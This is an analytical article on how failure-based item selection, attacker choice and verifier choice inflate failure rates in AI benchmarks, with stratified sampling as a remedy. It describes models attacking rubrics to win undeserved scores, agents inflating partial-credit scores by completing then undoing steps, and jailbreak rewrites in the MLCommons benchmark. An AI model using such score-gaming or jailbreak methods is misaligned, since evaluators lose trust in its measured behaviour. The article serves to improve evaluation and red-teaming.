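Only 26 of the stress items belong to the main set. The whole benchmark has 169 items, so the other 19 stress items must be the 19 that Qin and colleagues added later, after what they call targeted audits. The counts for each type agree with this. The main set has 25 items of each type, but the whole benchmark has 41 in which sources conflict, so 16 of the 19 additions are of that type.

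Haiku 4.5's results are then consistent with each other. Its 44 failures include at least 25 of the 26 shared items. If both columns use the same results, it failed at most 2 of the other 124 items in the main set.

The stress set therefore mixes two groups. In the original 150, 26 items (17%) met the failure rule. At that rate, about 3 of the 19 additions would have met it, but all 19 did. The audits presumably searched for hard items or kept only those. Leaving the additions out of the main set was sensible, because including them would have raised Haiku 4.5's full-set rate from 18% to about 27%, but Opus 5's only from 8% to 9.5%.

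The references' larger ratios come largely from the additions, so they don't show that selection within the original 150 items raised the references' failure rates by a larger factor than Opus 5's. All 12 of Opus 5's failures on the main set were among the 26 shared items, so it failed 46% of those. It failed 4 of the 19 additions (21%), while Haiku 4.5 failed at least 18. On the shared items alone, Opus 5's ratio is 5.8, which is higher than Haiku 4.5 could reach even by failing all 26.

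GPT-5.4-mini is a clearer case. It failed 39 items in the main set, and at most 26 of those can be shared items. So at least 13 were items the selection left out because no more than one reference had failed on them. The stress set doesn't count those failures, so GPT-5.4-mini looks better on it relative to the references.

The mix of item types affects the full-set rate too. These are the references' failure rates on the main set for each type:

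| Type of item (25 each) | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence too thin for an answer | 52% | 60% | 60% |
| Credible sources conflict | 16% | 24% | 24% |
| Demands a complete list that nobody can bound | 0% | 16% | 12% |
| Assumes a citation the packet lacks | 4% | 8% | 8% |
| Apparent support that other evidence undercuts | 8% | 0% | 4% |
| False premise | 0% | 0% | 0% |

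These models would have had full-set rates of 52% to 60% on a benchmark made only of the first type, and 0% on one made only of false premises. The 13% and 18% in the main table depend on the decision to write equal numbers of each.

### Fresh rubrics for the same items

A generator writes a different rubric each time, so some of the references' failures on the stress set may have been bad luck. Qin and colleagues had Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 write three new rubrics for each of the 45 items, and Opus 4.8 write six:

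| Reference generator | Original stress rate | Rate with fresh rubrics | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 71% | 63.3% | 53.7% to 73.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 81.5% | 70.4% to 91.1% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 82.2% | 73.3% to 90.4% |

The average of the three fell from 88% to 76%. This looks like regression to the mean and is close to the fall from 84% to 75% that the two-of-three rule produced in the worked example. *SkillsBench*, which tests whether packaged instructions called skills help AI agents, shows a similar pattern. When *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) selected the cases in which a skill seemed to hurt, the average loss was 56 points on the trials used to select them and 10 points on held-out trials.

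GPT-5.6 Sol was not a reference model, so selection should not have inflated its first failure rate on the stress items. Qin and colleagues had it write two more rubrics for 20 of the items. It failed 7 on the first attempt, 7 on the second and 6 on the third. We'd expect such a steady count, although 20 items are too few to rule out a modest fall. The verdict still changed on 3 of the 20 items.

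Selection may not explain the whole fall in the reference models' failures. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, which were not references, were also scored twice, and they failed 2 and 3 fewer stress items, respectively, the second time. Neither change was statistically significant, but both were in the same direction as the references' fall, so something else in the testing may have shifted slightly.

With fresh rubrics, the references' ratios drop to between 4.5 and 4.7, and Luna and Sonnet 5 move ahead of them. The ranking also moves back towards the full-set order. Opus 4.8 rises from eighth to fifth, and Haiku 4.5 ties with GPT-5.4-mini for last place at 82.2%. Most of the reshuffling in the main table could therefore come from scoring the references on the same results used to select the items.

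Qin and colleagues warn against comparing the fresh rates with the other generators' single results. They point out that the three references started near the ceiling, where results have more room to fall than to rise, so nobody knows which way the others would move. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact order, but there is no particular reason to expect a generator's result to fall on a second run if that generator played no part in the selection, and Sol's results support this. A more serious problem is that the researchers didn't test all the generators with exactly the same setup.

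Generating fresh rubrics removes the effect of luck in the original ones, but the items are still those selected for past failures. Haiku 4.5's failure rate was 27 percentage points above Opus 4.8's in the original stress results, 19 points above with fresh rubrics, and 5 points above on the full set. The 5-point gap is the appropriate estimate of how much worse Haiku 4.5 is at writing rubrics for this kind of question.

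A single rubric is also weak evidence about a single item. Opus 4.8's six rubrics gave a mix of passes and failures on 27 of the 45 items. Sonnet 4.6 had mixed results on 7 items and Haiku 4.5 on 12, but each had only three rubrics and so fewer chances for a mixed result.

### Can any rubric pass the stress set?

If every generator fails an item, the item may be impossible to pass. To check this, Qin and colleagues turned each item's certificate into a rubric that rewards the required honest behaviour and gives zero to any answer containing a prohibited claim. The attacker beat none of these 45 rubrics.

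This shows that high failure rates are not inevitable on these items, since each has a rubric that holds up against this attacker. It doesn't show that the certificates are right, because the verifier checks answers against the same certificate the rubric came from. If a certificate wrongly prohibits a true statement, the rubric and the verifier will both reject it. With only 45 items, a true failure rate of up to about 6% could still produce no failures.

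The second comparison was a crude rubric, the same for every item, that rewards decisive, well-cited answers and penalises hedging. It failed on 64% of the stress items. Seven of the eleven generators did at least as badly, although they had written a separate rubric for each question. Qin and colleagues suggest that detailed criteria can show the attacker what to write. For example, if a rubric awards points for stating a threshold, the attacker can earn them by stating one whether or not the evidence provides it.

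This comparison is unfair to the references because the crude rubric had no part in selecting the items. With fresh rubrics, Opus 4.8 falls to 63.3%, level with the crude rubric. GPT-5.5, Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek failed only one or two more items than the crude rubric. Among the generators, only GPT-5.4-mini, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 look clearly worse than the crude rubric.

The researchers ran both comparison rubrics only on the stress set, so the crude rubric has no full-set rate. Dividing its 64% stress-set rate by the generators' ratios would give an estimate between 12% and 20%, a range wide enough to place it near the top of the table or near the bottom.

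A generator could avoid every failure by writing rubrics that reward refusal. The benchmark includes 48 answerable questions to catch this. Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 each wrote a rubric for all 48, and in every case the correct answer scored higher than both a needless refusal and a confident wrong answer. The crude rubric also passed on the answerable questions it was tried on, so the test catches only very bad rubrics.

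Failure rates on the stress set fell somewhat when the instructions included a general request to reward faithful use of the evidence, without hinting that the question had no answer. Opus 5's rate fell from 36% to 22%, Sol's from 42% to 36%, and Sonnet 5's from 67% to 49%. Regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation because none of the three was a reference model. Only Sonnet 5's fall was statistically significant, and it would not be after correcting for testing three models.

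### Changing the verifier

The choice of verifier affects the stress rate as much as the choice of items does. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics by Opus 5, GPT-5.5's attacks on them, and the judge's scores fixed, and had three models check the attacks against the same certificates. The failure rate was 33.3% with Opus 5 as the verifier, 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol, and 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The next table compares this with other changes to the test, using only rubrics written by Opus 5. The starting rates differ slightly because GPT-5.5 wrote the attacks for the verifier experiment.

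| What changes | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Change in points | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items: full set to stress set | 8% | 36% | +28 | 4.4 |
| Verifier: Opus 5 to Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33% | 67% | +33 | 2.0 |
| Verifier: Opus 5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 33% | 76% | +42 | 2.3 |
| Generator's instructions: honesty request added | 36% | 22% | −13 | 0.6 |

Selection changes the rate by a larger multiple, but the verifier changes it by more percentage points. Verdicts by other AI judges can also vary a good deal. In a deception test, *ASSERT* (2026) found that the reported rate on identical transcripts rose from 80% to 95% when Grok 4.3 replaced Opus 4.7 as the judge.

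All three verifiers rejected the 15 attacks that Opus 5 rejected, so the dispute is over the rest. At least two of the three rejected 28 attacks, and at least one rejected 36. They may be reading the certificates differently. Some of their stated reasons are about whether an answer is honest overall, while others are about a specific requirement it didn't meet. The paper's formal definition supports the stricter reading, since an honest answer must satisfy every requirement in the certificate. On that reading, an answer can violate the certificate by leaving something out.

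Sol also rejected three of the 45 prewritten honest answers. Qin and colleagues examined those three and found that each departed from its certificate. One omitted required cautions about a small study, one credited a figure to the wrong source, and one left out a required number. Sol seems to have applied the written rules correctly in these cases, even if the rules require more than honesty.

Some evidence also supports Opus 5's verdicts. One of the benchmark's authors rated 40 answers without seeing the verifier's verdicts and agreed with 38 of them. But this was a single rater with a stake in the benchmark, and the 40 answers did not include the disputed ones. No human raters have judged the attacks on which the three verifiers disagree, so we don't know which failure rate is closest to the truth.

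The verifier also affects which items enter a stress set, since an item counts as failed only if the verifier finds a violation. Qin and colleagues changed the verifier only on the existing stress set and only for one generator's rubrics, so the effect on the full-set rates is unknown. On the stress set, Sol rejected 19 of the 30 attacks that Opus 5 had accepted. If Sol also rejected one in ten of the 138 full-set attacks that didn't count as failures, Opus 5's full-set rate would rise from 8% to 17%, and the stress rate of 76% would still be 4.4 times as high. If Sol rejected three in ten, the full-set rate would be 36%, and the stress rate would be only about twice as high.

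## What does a test with a held-out attacker settle?

In *ImpossibleRubrics*, models select the items, write the rubrics under test, attack them, judge the answers, and verify whether an attack broke the rules. Claude Opus 5 is an attacker, a verifier and one of the tested generators, and its attacks also helped select the stress set. Using the same attacker to select the stress set and to rank generators on it could be circular, so Qin and colleagues checked for this with GPT-5.5, a held-out attacker that had played no part in choosing the items.

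### What each overlap does to the rate

A held-out attacker removes only one of the possible overlaps between these jobs. Some overlaps raise the estimated failure rate, while others lower it.

| One model does both of these jobs | What can go wrong | Effect on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Selects items by failing them, then takes the test | The items include its own weak spots and bad luck | Too high for that model |
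| Attacks during selection, then attacks in the test | The items favour its way of attacking | Too high, mostly for models that resemble the reference models |
| Attacks and takes the test | The attacks may fit its weaknesses closely, or it may overlook the same loophole in both jobs | Either direction |
| Judges and takes the test | The judge may prefer its own style | Usually too low for that model |
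| Attacks and verifies | The verifier may accept the same false claims that the attacker believed | Too low |
| Judges or verifies during selection, then again in the test | The items include some that it wrongly marked as failures | Too high |

Qin and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 5 held back when attacking its own rubrics. The judge gave its attacks an average score of 99 out of 100, it never refused to attack, and it didn't mention recognising the rubric as its own in any of its 45 transcripts. This is only weak evidence that it didn't hold back, because a high score doesn't show that a stronger attack was impossible, and a model can be influenced by its own style without mentioning it.

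They also replaced the judge, Haiku, with Sonnet and then Opus on 60 fixed cases, and no final verdict changed. But only 10 of the 60 attacks had violated the certificate, so a new judge could have changed the verdict on only those 10. A GPT model had written all the rubrics, so the experiment never had Haiku judge answers with a rubric it had written itself.

In the previous section's verifier experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest of the three verifiers, even though the attacks came from GPT-5.5, another OpenAI model. If Sol was more lenient toward answers from OpenAI models, the effect was too small to offset its general strictness.

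### Two attackers on two sets

To find out what a held-out attacker changes, an evaluator needs to run both attackers on both the stress set and the full set. Suppose attackers A and B are equally strong. Each can exploit 100 weak spots in a full set of 1,000 items, and 60 of those weak spots are the same. The tested model fails with probability 0.8 on items that the attacker can exploit and 0.05 on all others. The evaluator runs attacker A once against a reference model with the same weaknesses and keeps the 125 or so items it fails. Both attackers then write new attacks on the tested model:

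| Attacker | Full set | Stress set | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (helped select the items) | 12.5% | 53% | 4.2 |
| B (held out) | 12.5% | 35% | 2.8 |

Running a held-out attacker on the stress set removes attacker dependence but not the effect of item selection. On the stress set, the failure rate drops from 53% under attacker A to 35% under attacker B. This drop measures attacker dependence, because the two attackers are equally strong on the full set. Under attacker B, the failure rate still rises from 12.5% on the full set to 35% on the stress set, which measures item selection without A's advantage. The rise occurs because the 60 shared weak spots make up 6% of the full set, but 48 of them are in the stress set, where they make up 38%.

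Evaluators need the full-set results because a held-out attacker may be weaker. Suppose B succeeded half as often as A on every item. The failure rate on the stress set would fall from 53% to about 27%, and an evaluator who tested only that set might attribute the drop to circularity. But the full-set rate would also halve, from 12.5% to about 6%, so the ratio of the two rates would still be 4.2.

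An attacker's refusals can also distort the comparison. In a side experiment, Qin and colleagues asked an attacker to argue that clearly answerable questions had no answer. In 11 of 36 cases, it declined and gave the correct answer instead. The scoring rule counted these refusals as successful attacks, although a refusal would usually count as a failed attack. Evaluators should report an attacker's refusals separately, however they are scored.

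### Swapping the attacker in ImpossibleRubrics

Qin and colleagues ran both attackers on both sets for one generator, Opus 5. They kept the rubrics, judge and verifier the same and changed only the attacker:

| Attacker | Failures on the full set | Failures on the stress set | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 150 (8.0%) | 16 of 45 (35.6%) | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 of 150 (6.7%) | 15 of 45 (33.3%) | 5.0 |

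The ratio did not fall under the held-out attacker, so this experiment gives no evidence that the high stress rate depends on Opus 5's attacks. All of GPT-5.5's successes on the full set, like Opus 5's, were on the 26 items that are also in the stress set.

The experiment is too small to rule out attacker dependence, though. The 95% interval for the change on the stress set runs from a fall of 13.3 percentage points to a rise of 8.9. A fall of 13 points would be more than a third of the original rate, about the same proportion as in the example with attackers A and B.

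Opus 5 was also not one of the three reference generators, whose failures determined the stress set. Qin and colleagues tested those three separately. Each wrote one new rubric for each of the 45 stress items, and both attackers attacked every rubric. With GPT-5.5 as the attacker, Sonnet 4.6 failed 18 percentage points more often than Opus 4.8 (95% interval 2 to 36), and Haiku 4.5 failed 22 points more often (95% interval 4 to 40).

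Neither interval includes zero, so we can be fairly confident that Opus 4.8 writes more robust rubrics for these 45 items against this attacker. But its lead could be anywhere from almost nothing to close to 40 points. Halving the width of the intervals would take about four times as many items.

We also can't tell whether the gaps stayed the same when the attacker changed, because Qin and colleagues don't report the gaps under Opus 5 for the same rubrics. The nearest comparison is their separate experiment with fresh rubrics, which gave gaps of 18 and 19 points. The new estimates are close to these, but their intervals are so wide that the held-out attacker could also have cut both gaps in half.

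Even with the held-out attacker, the estimated gap between Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.8 is 22 points, far above the 5 points on the full set. Qin and colleagues state that swapping the attacker does not remove the effect of selecting the items.

The two attackers reached the same verdict on the same rubric 80% of the time. If each beat about 76% of the rubrics and their successes were unrelated, they would agree about 64% of the time. Repeated runs with a single attacker agree only a little more often than the two attackers did. When Qin and colleagues repeated the test on 22 items with the same rubrics and models, 19 of the 22 verdicts stayed the same (86%). Much of the disagreement between attackers may therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

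### Keeping the jobs apart in a jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tried to keep these jobs separate when it designed its jailbreak test. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) measured how often eight open-weight systems gave unsafe answers to 264 hazardous requests, called *seeds*. They then rewrote the seeds as jailbreaks and measured the rate again.

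The researchers selected the seeds in four steps:

1. They gave about 12,000 prompts to 12 systems.
2. They kept a prompt if at least two of the systems answered unsafely.
3. They ranked the remaining prompts by how many systems answered safely, and kept the top 75 in each of 11 hazard categories.
4. Two people chose 24 prompts from each category, preferring those with a clear hazardous aim that were easy to rewrite.

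The second step selects for failure, but the third favours prompts that barely met the requirement, which are the most likely to have got in by luck. Suppose every system had a 5% chance of answering any prompt unsafely. About 12% of prompts would still get two or more unsafe answers. In a category with 1,000 prompts, about 118 would qualify, more than enough to fill the 75 places. On a fresh run, the systems would answer those prompts unsafely 5% of the time.

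The results are consistent with a good deal of luck in which seeds passed screening. Every seed drew unsafe answers from at least 2 of the 12 screening systems (17%), but the eight tested systems answered only 11.08% of the unaltered seeds unsafely. In the violent crime category, they gave 3 unsafe answers out of 192, while a 17% rate would have produced about 32. The screening systems may also have been less safe than the tested ones, which would contribute to the gap.

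Maple and colleagues don't name the 12 screening systems, so readers can't check whether any are among the eight tested. Their exclusion rule covers models that helped build the attacks or grade the answers, but not the screening systems. If a tested system took part in the screening, its unsafe rate on the unaltered seeds would probably be too high. That could make the system look more resistant to jailbreaks, because the benchmark's headline measure, the *Resilience Gap*, subtracts that rate from the rate under attack.

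Across all eight systems, jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe answers by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. The increase averaged about 21 points for the three smaller systems, which implies that it averaged close to zero for the five larger ones. Three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe answers when attacked.

The exclusion rule matters because the researchers tried different settings for each attack on three models and chose the settings that worked best. They left the roughly 15 prompts used for this out of the final test, but the attacks could still be unusually effective against those three models, so none of the three should have been among the tested systems.

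One of them was. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had helped choose the settings and had also generated prompts for one of the eleven attacks. The researchers tested the same model under a slightly different name, noticed the overlap only afterwards, and kept both the model and the attack. They calculated the most that this attack could have raised Qwen's unsafe rate. Let $R$ be the rate over all eleven attacks, written as a fraction. In the worst case, the affected attack always succeeds, and the other ten have an average rate of $(11R-1)/10$. Removing the affected attack would then lower the rate by

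$$R - \frac{11R-1}{10} = \frac{1-R}{10}.$$

If Qwen's rate were 30%, for example, it would fall by at most 7 percentage points. Maple and colleagues state that even the largest possible fall would not change Qwen's grade. But this bound covers only the attack that Qwen helped write. Qwen also helped choose the settings, which could have raised its rate on the other ten attacks too. The researchers give no bound for that effect, although they acknowledge that Qwen's Resilience Gap may be too high. Qwen is also one of only three smaller systems, so a 7-point error in its rate would shift their average gap by more than 2 points.

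The benchmark also used the same automated evaluator to screen the seeds and grade the final answers. Prompts were therefore more likely to be selected if the evaluator tends to wrongly mark safe answers to them as unsafe. In a sample of answers labelled by people, it marked 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. This error rate must have been lower in the benchmark, where the evaluator marked only 18.65% of all answers under attack as unsafe, but we don't know how much lower.

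### Attacks made for each target

A test that uses the same attacks on every system can understate how vulnerable some of them are, because attacks written for one system may miss another's weak spots. *PartHackBench* (Yang, Xie and Xiong, 2026) tested automated scorers that give AI agents partial credit for unfinished tasks, and compared shared attacks with attacks made for each scorer.

The attacker, a DeepSeek model, writes a series of actions that makes the same lasting progress as an honest attempt but aims for a higher score. For example, it might complete a step and then undo it. A separate program checks that both attempts end with the same progress, so any extra credit is the scorer's mistake. An attack succeeds if it gains more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

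The researchers first made attacks against a simple rule that gives credit for the most progress an agent reached at any point, even if it later undid some of it. They tried these shared attacks on two AI judges, then had the attacker write new ones for each judge:

| Scorer | Shared attacks that succeeded | Average extra credit | Attacks made for this scorer that succeeded | Average extra credit |
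|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-progress rule | 10 of 15 | 0.252 | 10 of 15 | 0.252 |
| DeepSeek judge | 1 of 15 | 0.022 | 4 of 14 | 0.069 |
| Gemini judge | 1 of 15 | 0.017 | 3 of 15 | 0.048 |

On the shared attacks, the rule gave over eleven times as much undeserved credit as the DeepSeek judge. When each scorer was tested on attacks made for it, the rule gave less than four times as much. The rule did worse in both tests, but the shared attacks exaggerated the difference because the attacker had designed them to beat the rule.

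The samples are small, and for both judges the 95% intervals for the two kinds of attack overlap. The targeted results are also somewhat circular, because the attacker had three tries at each task, and Yang and colleagues kept the try that the target scored highest, then used the same score to measure the extra credit. This would favour lucky scores if a judge were inconsistent. The Gemini judge's scores for the same attempt typically varied by only about 0.009, so luck can explain little of its rise from 0.017 to 0.048. The DeepSeek judge ran on the same model as the attacker, which might help explain why it gave slightly more undeserved credit than the Gemini judge.

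Commercial chatbots show a similar contrast. Cisco tested 15 of them with fixed single prompts and with attacks that adapt over a conversation. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the models ranked differently in the two tests. Several failed far more often under the adaptive attacks, but Amazon's three models failed less often.

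Yang and colleagues also show how much the failure rate depends on the denominator. A valid attack was one that ended with the same progress as the honest attempt, and on some tasks the attacker found none. The DeepSeek judge's failure rate is 4 in 14 (29%) over tasks with a valid attack and 4 in 18 (22%) over all tasks.

Leaving out the tasks where the attacker found no valid attack can create differences between scorers. The most-progress rule and a variant that also checks whether the agent itself made the progress both failed on 10 of all 18 tasks. With those tasks left out, the failure rate is 10 of 15 (67%) for the original and 10 of 16 (63%) for the variant. The variant's rate is lower because the attacker found a valid attack on one more task for it but didn't succeed on any more tasks.

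The rate over all tasks also has a weakness, because it counts a task as a pass when the attacker gives up after three tries, even though a more persistent attacker might have succeeded. Evaluators should therefore report both rates, as Yang and colleagues do, along with the number of tries.

### Letting the other models choose the items

An evaluator can also separate selection from testing through *leave-one-out selection*, which scores each model only on items selected because other models failed them. This removes the effect of a model's own luck without any new runs. Suppose three models each have a 10% chance of failing any item. If the evaluator keeps every item that at least one of them failed and scores the same runs, each model's failure rate will be about 37%. The rate will be 10% if each model is scored only on items that at least one of the other two failed.

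We can work out leave-one-out rates for the three reference generators in *ImpossibleRubrics*, assuming that their published stress results are the ones Qin and colleagues used for selection. At least two references failed each of the 45 items, so no item had more than one pass. Opus 4.8 passed 13 items, Sonnet 4.6 passed 2 and Haiku 4.5 passed 1, which leaves 29 that all three failed. Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 therefore both failed 42 items (the 29 plus the 13 that only Opus 4.8 passed), and Opus 4.8 failed 29 of those:

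| Generator | Items both others failed | Leave-one-out rate | Original stress rate | Rate with fresh rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 42 | 69% | 71% | 63% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 94% | 96% | 82% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 30 | 97% | 98% | 82% |

The leave-one-out rates are only slightly below the original stress rates, while fresh rubrics lowered the rates much more. One likely reason is that items on which both other models failed are harder than the stress set as a whole. Also, if Qin and colleagues added the 19 later items after seeing all three models' results, the left-out model's results still influenced the selection.

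The main drawback of leave-one-out selection is that the models are no longer tested on the same items. Opus 4.8's rate comes from 42 items and Haiku 4.5's from 30, with only 29 in common. Both models failed all 29, so a paired comparison is useless. Two models will always fail every item they share when the rule selects an item for one model only if every other model failed it.

A looser rule avoids that problem, but it can still be unfair to models that have relatives in the group. Suppose models A, B and C each fail 100 of 1,000 items every time. A and B come from the same family and fail the same 100, while C fails a different 100. If the evaluator scores each model on the items that at least one of the others failed, A and B are each scored on 200 items and fail 50% of them, while C is scored on 100 items and fails none. Yet all three fail 10% of the full set, and each would fail 50%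 of a single stress set containing every item that any of them failed.

A better option is to compare two models on the same items, selected by models unrelated to either. But each pair may need a different set of items, so the results may not produce a consistent ranking. For example, A could beat B and B could beat C, while C beats A.

### How independent is a held-out attacker?

Attackers can also be related to each other. In the earlier example, attackers A and B shared 60 of their 100 weak spots. If B had instead come from the same model family as A and could exploit exactly the same items, it would also make the model fail 53% of the stress set. The evaluator might then conclude that the choice of attacker doesn't matter, even though a very different attacker, such as a human specialist, could get a much lower rate. A lower ratio of stress rate to full-set rate under a held-out attacker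 is therefore evidence of attacker dependence, but an unchanged ratio shows only that these two attackers tend to succeed on the same items.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5 come from different companies, which makes the swap in *ImpossibleRubrics* more informative than a swap between two Anthropic models. But both may have learned similar habits from similar training data. Two of the tested generators, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Flash, had the same result on 32 of the 45 stress items, compared with about 25 if their failures were unrelated. Qin and colleagues take this as a sign that the difficulty lies mostly in the items. Shared training data could produce the same pattern, and testing more language models trained in similar ways wouldn't show which explanation is right.

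The MLCommons benchmark's exclusion rule has a similar gap. Besides Qwen, the models used to choose the attack settings were Gemma 2 9B and DeepSeek-R1, and the tested systems include two newer Gemma models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The larger Gemma model and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it, so the attacks don't seem to have been especially effective against them. Maple and colleagues can't tell whether those two systems resisted the attacks or failed to understand the rewritten requests. For the next version, they plan to exclude any system that is the same model as one used to build the attacks, whatever name it runs under. That rule would have excluded Qwen but would still allow the newer Gemma and DeepSeek models.

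## How can the full-set rate be estimated without running every item?

An evaluator can often estimate a new model's full-set rate by running a small fraction of the items, but some of those items have to come from outside the stress set.

### Why reweighting the stress results fails

When a sample favours some items over others, statisticians correct for it by weighting. The *Horvitz-Thompson estimator*, from 1952, divides each result by the item's inclusion probability. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the system fails item $i$ and 0 if it passes, let $\pi_i$ be the item's inclusion probability, and let $D$ be the items drawn from a full set of $N$. The estimate is

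$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in D} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

An item with a one-in-ten chance of being drawn gets a weight of ten when it is drawn. It appears in a tenth of samples, so on average it counts once, as it would if every item were run.

Reweighting the stress results cannot recover the full-set rate, because items outside the stress set had no chance of being drawn and so have no results to weight.

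Selection depends partly on luck, so even an easy item might enter the stress set. The full-set rate can therefore be estimated from the stress set if each item's chance of selection is known and above zero. In the earlier population of 100 weak spots and 900 ordinary items, a fresh run on the stress set gives about 64 failures on weak spots and 2.25 on ordinary items. Dividing these counts by the chances of selection, 0.8 and 0.05, gives 80 + 45 = 125 failures in 1,000, which is the correct rate of 12.5%. The example supplies those chances, but a real evaluator would have to run the reference model many times on the full set to learn them, and any item the model never fails would still have a selection probability of zero.

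Stress results alone do put limits on the full-set rate. Suppose the stress set contains 30% of the items and a model fails 60% of those. These failures make up 18% of the full set. The model might pass all of the other items or fail all of them, so its full-set rate lies between 18% and 88%. In general, for a stress set with a share $W$ of the items and a stress rate $s$,

$$W s \;\le\; \text{full-set rate} \;\le\; W s + (1 - W).$$

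If we assume the other items are no harder than the selected ones, the upper limit falls to 60%. This assumption is reasonable for a model that resembles the reference models. It was wrong for model B in the earlier example, which failed 8% of the stress set but 12.5% of the full set.

The limits are even wider for a small stress set. Haiku 4.5 failed at least 25 of the 26 stress items in the main set of *ImpossibleRubrics*. From that alone, its full-set failure rate could be anywhere from 17% to 100%, and the actual rate was 18%.

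### Adding a random sample of the rest

The evaluator can close the gap by running a random sample of the items outside the stress set. If the model fails 5% of them, the estimated full-set rate is

$$0.3 \times 60\% + 0.7 \times 5\% = 21.5\%.$$

This is *stratified sampling*, in which the evaluator divides the full set into parts, called strata, and samples each separately. It also gives a Horvitz-Thompson estimate, with one inclusion probability for each stratum.

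Suppose the evaluator can afford 100 runs. The *standard error*, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, depends on how the evaluator divides them:

| Runs on the stress set | Runs on the rest | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 5.1 points |
| 70 | 30 | 3.3 points |
| 49 | 51 | 3.0 points |
| 30 | 70 | 3.2 points |
| Simple random sample of 100 from the full set | | 4.1 points |

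To find the best split, write $W_h$ for a stratum's share of the full set, $p_h$ for its failure rate and $n_h$ for the number of runs it gets. If the sample is a small part of each stratum, the squared standard error is

$$\frac{W_1^2\,p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{W_2^2\,p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}.$$

One extra run in stratum $h$ lowers its term by about $W_h^2\,p_h(1-p_h)/n_h^2$. At the best split, moving a run from one stratum to the other gains nothing, so these reductions are equal. Taking square roots gives

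$$n_h \propto W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}.$$

Statisticians call this rule Neyman allocation. A stratum gets more runs if it is larger or if its failure rate is closer to 50%. In the example, the two values are 0.147 and 0.153, so the runs are split almost evenly between the two strata. A simple random sample would need about 188 runs to be as precise.

The evaluator doesn't know the failure rates in advance, but a rough guess is good enough. Allocating runs in proportion to the size of each stratum (the 30–70 split) gives most of the benefit. Putting 90 runs on the stress set gives a worse estimate than ignoring the strata and sampling at random.

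Past failures don't bias this estimate because they determine only how the evaluator divides the items into strata, and any division is valid if the evaluator fixes it before seeing the tested model's results. A poor division just saves fewer runs. If the stress set was selected partly using the tested model's earlier results, the evaluator has to run the model again on those items.

### When the sample contains no failures

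If the model passes every sampled item outside the stress set, the standard error formula gives zero for that stratum, which wrongly implies that its failure rate is known exactly. A better approach is to find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ passes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper 95% limit of about $3/n$. With 51 passes and no failures, the rate outside the stress set could be up to 5.9%, which would add 4.1 points to the full-set rate.

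The results for Opus 5 in *ImpossibleRubrics* show what this means in practice. All 12 of its failures on the main set were among the 26 stress items. An evaluator who ran those 26 items and a random 30 of the other 124 would have seen 12 failures in 56 runs, none of them outside the stress set. Up to 10 of the 124 could still be failures, so the full-set rate would be between 8% and about 15%. (This is slightly tighter than the $3/n$ rule because 30 items are a large share of 124.)

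It takes many runs to show that failures are rare outside the stress set. Suppose the stress set has 1% of the items and a model fails half of them, which adds 0.5 percentage points to the full-set failure rate. After 300 runs on the other items with no failures, their failure rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean about twice as many failures as in the stress set. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs with no failures.

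Small random samples can miss rare failures completely. In *Operation is the hardest teacher*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) drew test images for a neural network that misreads 0.95% of handwritten digits. At a small sample size, 18 of their 30 random samples contained no errors, so each of those 18 gave an estimated accuracy of 100%. We'd expect about that many from samples of 50 images, because a network with this error rate has a 62% chance of reading all 50 correctly.

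### Drawing likely failures more often

An evaluator who has some idea of where the failures are can give each item its own chance of being drawn. The estimate stays unbiased as long as the evaluator records these chances and uses them to weight the results. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) developed this approach for cases where correct answers are expensive to obtain.

Suppose the evaluator draws items one at a time from a set of $N$, puts each back, and picks item $i$ with probability $q_i$. Each result gets the weight $1/(Nq_i)$, so an item with twice the average chance of being picked counts half as much. Ideally, the evaluator draws items in proportion to how badly the model does on them. For example, if a model always fails 50 of 1,000 items and never fails the others, the evaluator could draw only from those 50. Each draw would be a failure with a weight of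 50/1,000, so a single draw would give the correct rate, 5%.

The other 950 items can be left out here because they would add nothing to the total. But to know that, the evaluator would already have to know which items the model fails, which would make the test unnecessary. Kossen and colleagues therefore estimate how likely the tested model is to be wrong by using the predictions of another model, a *surrogate*, in place of the correct answers.

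They don't put items back, so the weights have to allow for the shrinking pool. Suppose the evaluator draws $M$ items in total. Write $r_m$ for the $m$-th item's chance of being picked at that step, divided by the average chance of the items that remain. Its weight is

$$v_m = (1 - c_m) + \frac{c_m}{r_m}, \qquad c_m = \frac{N-M}{N-m}.$$

If every remaining item has the same chance, $r_m = 1$ and the weight is 1, as in simple random sampling.

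For image classifiers, this method needed about a quarter as many labelled images as random sampling on simpler datasets and about half as many on a harder one. Without the weights, the same samples clearly overestimated the error because they contained a disproportionate share of failures, which is also why a stress rate exceeds a full-set rate.

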